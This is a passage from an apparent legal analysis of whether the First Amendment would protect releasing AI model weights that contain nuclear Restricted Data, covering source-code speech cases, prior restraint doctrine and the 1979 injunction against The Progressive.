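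Two later decisions have held up better. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which concerned a program that decrypted films on DVD, Judge Newman's opinion for the appeals court treated the program as speech that also had nonspeech elements. The court upheld an order against posting the program because the order was "content neutral", meaning that it targeted what the program did, not any ideas it expressed.

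A court that followed these decisions probably would not exclude weights from the First Amendment just because they run on a computer. It would ask how expressive the file is and what the government is trying to prevent. The second question could help a developer, because an order against weights for containing nuclear secrets would target information. That looks much more like a restriction on content than the order in *Corley*, which targeted a program's function.

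#### The case for protection

In *Brief of Amicus Curiae*, filed by Epps, law professors who supported Bernstein argued that a program's function does not determine how far the First Amendment protects it, and that judges should not decide how expressive a piece of code is.

The free speech argument for publishing weights is strongest in research. Scientists publish weights so that others can check their results, much as they publish data. When researchers train a model to test a claim, such as that filtering the training data keeps out hazardous biology, the weights are part of the evidence for their paper. A company that releases a model mainly to attract customers has a weaker claim to protection.

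A ban on the weights would also deprive users of a tool for speaking. Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with a language model, as an extension of their own speech. But governments regulate plenty of tools that people use to speak, so users' interest in speaking probably cannot protect the weights by itself.

The government would also have to argue both that the weights convey nuclear information to people, to show that they are Restricted Data, and that they only give instructions to a machine, to show that they are not speech. These positions can be reconciled, since the radar-absorbing tiles of the 1960s carried secret information and nobody would call them speech. Still, the file resembles a document more closely the more easily the public can read a secret out of the weights.

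### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order that stops expression before publication. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court suggested a few narrow exceptions, such as for publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Two justices would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm.

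Warren decided that the hydrogen bomb article met both tests, and he compared its technical details to troop movements. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they described events at least three years old, the government had given no convincing reason why they endangered security, and no specific statute covered them. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry, the case is one of the few in American history in which a court has stopped the publication of a story.

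Warren's reasoning is weakest on whether the harm would be immediate. An enemy can sink a troopship the day after a newspaper prints its sailing date, but by Warren's own account, the hydrogen bomb article would only have sped up a large industrial effort. Harm from a secret in a model's weights is less immediate still, because somebody has to extract the secret and recognise it first.

When the law requires permission to publish, courts instead ask whether officials have too much discretion and whether applicants have adequate safeguards. The Ninth Circuit panel objected that export officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought publication was inconsistent with American security and foreign policy interests. Officials had 90 days to decide, but no time limit applied once they referred an application to the President, and courts could not review the final decision.

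The Energy Department's procedure would raise less concern about discretion, because the director of its Office of Classification has to apply listed criteria. But it has a similar problem with delay, because the Secretary has no deadline for decisions about privately generated information.

Mark and Scher apply these two tests to AI policies. They expect courts to treat the classification of AI research as a "classic" prior restraint, which requires the government to prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They expect courts to treat a requirement for approval before releasing a model as an "administrative" prior restraint, and probably to allow it even if the First Amendment covers models. The Atomic Energy Act does not fit neatly into either category. The department's review before release works like an approval requirement, but if the review found a secret, the government would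 then seek the kind of order it won in 1979.

#### An article, an output and a file of weights

An article is the most clearly protected of these, but also the easiest for a court to handle, because a judge can read it and the government can ask for particular cuts. Warren emphasised that officials wanted to delete only certain technical passages, and that the magazine could make its case against secrecy without them. Before issuing the injunction, he offered to appoint a mediation panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer as chair. It would have reported within ten days, but at least one side declined.

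Nobody knows the text of a model's outputs in advance, so an order against them would have to require something like a content filter. A filter strict enough to stop nuclear secrets would also block harmless answers to many users, which would make the order a broad restraint on speech even if its purpose is narrow. Once an answer exists, a judge can read it like an article and forbid anyone to publish that particular text.

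Weights have a weaker claim to be expression, but an order against them would suppress far more. A company might have to withhold an entire model because of one figure, since it could not cut the figure like a paragraph unless the model had been trained with a removable nuclear module. A court that cared about narrow orders, as Warren did, might ask the company to retrain or modify the model before banning its release outright.

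The government's best argument would be what Warren called the "disparity of risk" between a mistaken injunction and a nuclear war. This reasoning suits open weights better than it suited the magazine, because people can extract new secrets from a released file as methods improve. But it would also seem to justify restricting weights when the secret is trivial or very hard to recover, since almost any restriction looks reasonable next to thermonuclear war.

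A judge should therefore want evidence of how often an outsider could get the secret from the weights, at what cost, and whether other public models already give the same answer. A short order that allowed time for those tests would be much easier to justify than a permanent ban. But even a temporary order can do lasting commercial damage. The injunction against *The Progressive* lasted just over six months, and the magazine could still publish its article afterwards, but a new AI model delayed that long might attract few users.
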